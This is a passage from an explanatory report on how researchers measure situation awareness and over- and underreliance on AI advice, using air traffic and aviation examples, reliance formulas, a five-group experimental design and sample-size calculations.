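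The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The researcher freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the screens and asks questions that cover perception, comprehension and projection. On the Hamburg flight, the questions might be how much fuel is on board, whether that is enough to reach Berlin with the required reserve, and how much will be left on landing at Hanover. The researcher then compares the answers with those of experts who know everything about the scenario.

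*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies and found more evidence for SAGAT than for any of the other 37 tools it identified. SAGAT detected a difference in 85.5% of the 152 studies where awareness should have differed between conditions, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. This evidence comes from very few reviews, although they cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers.

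SAGAT needs long scenarios. Moens and colleagues advise against freezing the simulation in the first three minutes, and recommend at least two or three freezes, three to six minutes apart, with 10 to 15 questions at each. The air traffic runs with faulty position data lasted just over three minutes, so they were too short for SAGAT.

The questions can also prompt people to consider things they might otherwise have missed. For example, asking the pilots how many other aircraft were heading for Hanover would have led them to think about traffic.

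In an alternative called SPAM, the researcher asks questions and times the answers while the simulation keeps running. People can look things up on the screen, as they would at work. But SPAM detected only 64% of the expected differences, and in 6 of 15 studies it harmed performance or increased workload.

People who know more about a situation don't necessarily perform much better. A meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and performance, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. A display could therefore raise SAGAT scores without noticeably improving decisions.

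### Asking people how well they understood

Self-ratings are easy to collect and don't interrupt the work, but they seem to measure confidence more than awareness. Most of the studies that Moens and colleagues cite found no significant correlation between the most common self-rating scale and tests with right and wrong answers. People may also rate their awareness higher after things have gone well, even if only by luck.

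In Nuthalapati and colleagues' small test of improved SHAP charts, 84% of participants called the improvements "very helpful" for their understanding. But when people had misread the original chart without realising it, they found the mistake only 56% of the time after seeing the improved version.

Confidence is still worth measuring alongside a test of knowledge, because someone who is confident and wrong has little reason to check.

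### Thinking aloud and diagnosing the fault

Researchers can ask participants to think aloud to learn which facts they considered and why they chose as they did. In the Hamburg study, researchers learned this way that two pilots had avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer, not because of traffic.

But people don't say everything they think, so a pilot who never mentions traffic may still have considered it. Talking can also slow people down or prompt them to justify a choice they would otherwise have made without much thought. Somebody also has to interpret the comments, ideally without knowing which display each person used.

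Fault diagnosis is a stricter test because people have to say what is wrong and why. It shows whether they understand a problem well enough to choose a remedy. However, the results depend on the scoring rule. In the 2017 air traffic experiment, a participant who noticed that a zone looked odd but gave the wrong cause scored no better than one who noticed nothing.

Asking participants "What is wrong?" reveals that something is wrong. Researchers can reduce this problem by also asking the question in runs without a fault and counting how often participants report one anyway.

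### A correct diagnosis and an accepted mistake

Suppose aircraft B broadcasts a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its real one, as in the earlier example, and an AI system recommends turning aircraft A 5 degrees left. After the turn, A would pass only 1.7 miles from B. Three controllers, Maria, Tom and Priya, see this recommendation.

Maria notices that B's zone doesn't line up with its radar symbol and correctly explains that the broadcast position is lagging. She knows the recommended turn is too small. But she can't steer A in the simulator until she accepts or rejects the recommendation, so she presses "accept" and immediately turns A 20 degrees left. Tom doesn't notice the fault. He rejects the recommendation because he always prefers a wide margin, and also turns A 20 degrees left. Priya doesn't notice the fault either, and accepts the recommendation.

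| Controller | Diagnosis | Response to wrong advice | Closest distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Correct | Accepted, so counted as overreliance | 6.9 miles |
| Tom | None | Rejected, so counted as appropriate | 6.9 miles |
| Priya | None | Accepted, so counted as overreliance | 1.7 miles |

Maria ranks above Tom on a measure of understanding but below him on a measure of reliance, although their aircraft end up on the same heading. The reliance measure also puts Maria in the same category as Priya, whose aircraft breaks the five-mile minimum. Many participants in the 2017 experiment used the "accept" button as Maria did.

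Besides recording where each aircraft goes, researchers could ask the controllers afterwards why they accepted or rejected the advice. They could also let controllers steer without responding to the recommendation first, so Maria would not need to accept it just to be able to steer.

### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

Decision accuracy is the most common measure in the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, used in 16 of them. It measures the result that matters most, but not how people reached it. Someone who accepts every recommendation from an AI system that is right 80% of the time will score 80% even if they don't understand the situation.

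Studies give a clearer picture when they separately measure both overreliance and underreliance. Thirteen of the 22 studies reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. If a study doesn't measure underreliance, a fall in overreliance could mean that participants became more sceptical of all AI advice.

Studies that use the stricter definition of overreliance also need two figures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for them:

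$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{switched to right advice}}{\text{initially wrong, with right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{kept a right answer}}{\text{initially right, with wrong advice}}$$

In the earlier example of ten pilots, two of the six who had first chosen well switched to the wrong advice, so relative self-reliance was four out of six, or 67%. Relative AI reliance can't be calculated because none of the ten received correct advice.

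Researchers can misjudge what people need even when they have both error rates. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the harm of following AI too often or too rarely from the harm of following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a person and an AI system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. The person sides with the AI on 70 questions, the ideal number, but the AI is right on only 50 of those. The person correctly rejects the AI's answer on 10 of the other 30, so they get 60 questions right in total, fewer than the 70 they would have got by always following the AI.

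The overreliance rate is 20 out of 30, or 67%. The person needs help telling good advice from bad. Just trusting the AI less could lower their accuracy, because if they rejected more advice at random, they would lose more right answers than they gained.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Most of the loss in performance came from people following the AI on the wrong questions. Bansal and others had suspected that explanations failed to help because they led people to rely on the AI too much. People did follow it too often, but this lowered their performance very little.

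### Time and workload

Decision time shows how much checking slows people down, which matters in an emergency, when a delay can itself be dangerous. But a quick decision may mean either that the display made the answer obvious or that the person didn't check. Comparing times for right and wrong advice helps, because people who take longer over wrong advice may have sensed a problem, even if they end up accepting the advice.

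Low workload is just as ambiguous, whether researchers measure it with a questionnaire or with the brain recordings described earlier. High workload can reduce awareness. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. A display that takes a lot of effort to read could therefore reduce the awareness it is supposed to improve.

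### A comparison that isolates the display

To show that a domain display helps people check advice, researchers need to separate its effect from the effects of the advice and of having more to look at. They can do this by randomly assigning people to five groups. "No aid" means having only the ordinary tools of the job, such as a radar screen, since nobody could decide without any information.

For each case, half the people who receive advice should get correct advice and half should get wrong advice. Otherwise, the wrong advice might happen to fall on the hardest cases. For the Hamburg closure, half would see Berlin recommended and half Hanover. The groups without advice decide the same cases. The following results are invented.

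| Group | Right decisions when the advice is right | Right decisions when the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60% | 60% |
| Display alone | 75% | 75% |
| Advice alone | 85% | 35% |
| Advice with a model explanation | 88% | 33% |
| Advice with the display | 86% | 55% |

The groups without advice score the same in both columns because the cases are the same. Researchers compare each pair of groups to answer a different question.

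| Groups compared | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Display alone and no aid | Does the display help people decide by themselves? | Yes, by 15 points |
| Advice alone and no aid | What does the advice do by itself? | It adds 25 points when right and costs 25 when wrong |
| Advice with the display and advice alone | Does the display help people resist wrong advice without making them reject right advice? | Yes, it adds 20 points when the advice is wrong and 1 when it is right |
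| Advice with the display and advice with an explanation | Is the display a better check than an explanation? | It is 22 points better when the advice is wrong and 2 points worse when it is right |
| Advice with the display and display alone | What does advice do to people who can already see the situation? | It adds 11 points when right and costs 20 when wrong |

In this example, the display helps people resist wrong advice, but they would still have done better on those cases with no advice. The study of nurses and misleading predictions included a comparison with no advice. MAHALO, the air traffic project, compared advice with and without a display, but only when the advice was right.

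As in joint activity testing, researchers should keep the results for right and wrong advice separate. They can then calculate how often people would be right with a particular AI system. If the AI were right 80% of the time, people with only the display or only the advice would be right in 75% of cases, while people with both would be right in about 80%.

The cases also need to be ones where people can add something to the AI's advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with explanations alone, the AI's answer alone, or both. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing from combining their judgement with the AI's. Such an experiment is unlikely to show that a person and an AI can do better together, however good the display is.

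### How many people does it take?

Suppose half the people with advice alone follow a wrong recommendation, and researchers hope the display will reduce this to 30%. Each person makes one decision. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power), using a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. With $p_1=0.5$, $p_2=0.3$ and an average $\bar p=0.4$, the number of people in each group is

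$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 93.$$

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Five groups of 93 people would require 465 people in total. Fisher's exact test would need about 103 people per group.

The pilot study had eight people per group. With groups that small, a two-sided Fisher's test would detect a fall from 50% to 30% only about 6% of the time. A significant result would require a difference of at least five people out of eight, or 63 percentage points. If the true difference were 20 points, any significant result would overstate it at least threefold.

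Researchers can recruit fewer people by asking each for several decisions, but one person's decisions tend to be alike. If each person receives $m$ wrong recommendations and the correlation between one person's responses is $\rho$, the total number of decisions needed rises by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With four wrong recommendations each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 45 people instead of 93. If everybody either accepted all four or rejected all four, the extra decisions would add no information. People who notice several errors may also become more suspicious than they would be at work.

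### What could anyone have learned from the display?

When people make bad decisions with a display, either the display lacks the necessary information or they fail to use it. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) separates these explanations by comparing people with the kind of ideal user described earlier.

In one example, somebody has to decide each night whether to salt a car park. The forecast low is always 5°C, but some forecasts are more uncertain than others, so the chance of freezing is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often. The person loses 10 points for salting on a night that doesn't freeze and 100 for failing to salt on a night that does.

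Without a forecast, an ideal user knows only that the average chance of freezing is about 8%. The best policy is then never to salt, which loses an average of 7.96 points a night. An ideal user who can see each forecast's uncertainty salts on the two riskier kinds of night and loses only 5.69, so the information is worth 2.27 points a night. A display that shows only the expected temperature is worth nothing because it shows 5°C every night, and no amount of training would help people use it better.

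Suppose people see the full forecast but never salt. Researchers can investigate why by asking them for the chance of freezing. If they say 7% every night, they haven't picked up the differences between forecasts, and designers should try drawing the uncertainty more clearly. If they say 3% on the safer nights and 7% on the riskier ones, they have noticed the difference but don't act on it, because both numbers are below the roughly 9% chance at which salting starts to pay. An ideal user who heard only their answers would know to salt whenever they said 7%. They need to learn when to salt, and a clearer chart wouldn't help much.

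Wu and colleagues used the method to reanalyse an experiment by Fernandes and others, in which people used displays of predicted bus arrivals to decide when to leave for the stop. Fernandes and others reported that with one display, about 80% of decisions earned more than 90% of the best possible score. But someone who ignored the display and always left at the same well-chosen time would have earned between 90% and 96% of the best possible score, so the high scores were weak evidence that the display had helped.

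In another reanalysed experiment, people looked at charts of predicted scores in a fantasy sports game and decided whether to pay for a new player. Their decisions were better than their probability estimates suggested, even though those estimates contained much of the information they needed. Someone who answers a question about a display badly may therefore still have learned enough from it to act well.

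The benchmark can't assess the Hamburg decision alone, because all the pilots faced the same facts and the best answer never varied. It also assumes that researchers know what information people have, but some pilots knew about the traffic from experience. Guo and colleagues' 2025 work on explanations partly allows for such private knowledge by collecting people's unaided decisions and treating them as another source of information.

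### How researchers evaluate displays in practice

Few studies test close to 93 of the intended users per group. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026), a survey of tools that let people work with visualisations through language models, found user evaluations in 25 of 48 papers, with a median of 12 participants. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309 people, but 20 of the 22 used novices. Researchers can recruit hundreds of people online for a simple task, but few can recruit that many specialists, such as air traffic controllers.

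Many evaluations also collect only opinions. Stanford HAI's *Shortcomings of Visualizations for Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2023) describes Hariharan Subramonyam and Jessica Hullman's review of 52 papers on visual tools for people who build and test AI models. Only a third of the papers reported whether using the tool changed a model's performance. The testers were often a few experts, some of whom had helped design the tool and so already knew how to read it.

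*A Review and Analysis of Evaluation Practices in VIS Domain Applications* (Xing, Cantareira and colleagues, 2025) classifies the evaluations in 140 papers by who took part, when they took place, what they tested and how. These details matter when comparing studies, because "expert evaluation" can mean either an interview with a co-designer or a timed test with new users.

### From one experiment to another decision

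Even a large, careful experiment covers only certain decisions. *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid* (Kale, 2025) criticises two common ways of applying results to other situations. Some researchers treat reading a chart as a separate skill, so they expect a chart that works for bus times to work for any similar data. Others describe one workplace in detail but don't say which details affect the result, so readers have to guess whether the result applies to them.

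Kale argues that researchers should give more attention to utility, meaning how much each outcome matters to the person deciding. In the car park example, suppose a frozen, unsalted car park loses the user 1,000 points instead of 100. Salting is then the better choice whenever the chance of freezing is above about 1%. The user has to tell a 0.6% chance from a 4.8% chance, whereas before the important difference was between 4.8% and 10.6%. A chart that makes one of these differences obvious may hide the other, so the display that works best in one experiment might not work best in the other, even though the weather is the same.

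Kale argues this from decision theory and doesn't test it with users. Some results probably transfer, since a label that people can't read will be useless whatever the stakes. But the argument is a good reason to be careful with experiments that pay online participants a few cents for a right answer. Professionals have their own views of how serious a mistake is, and researchers often don't know them. Kale recommends asking them, as Fernandes and colleagues did when they surveyed bus passengers before setting the rewards in their experiment.
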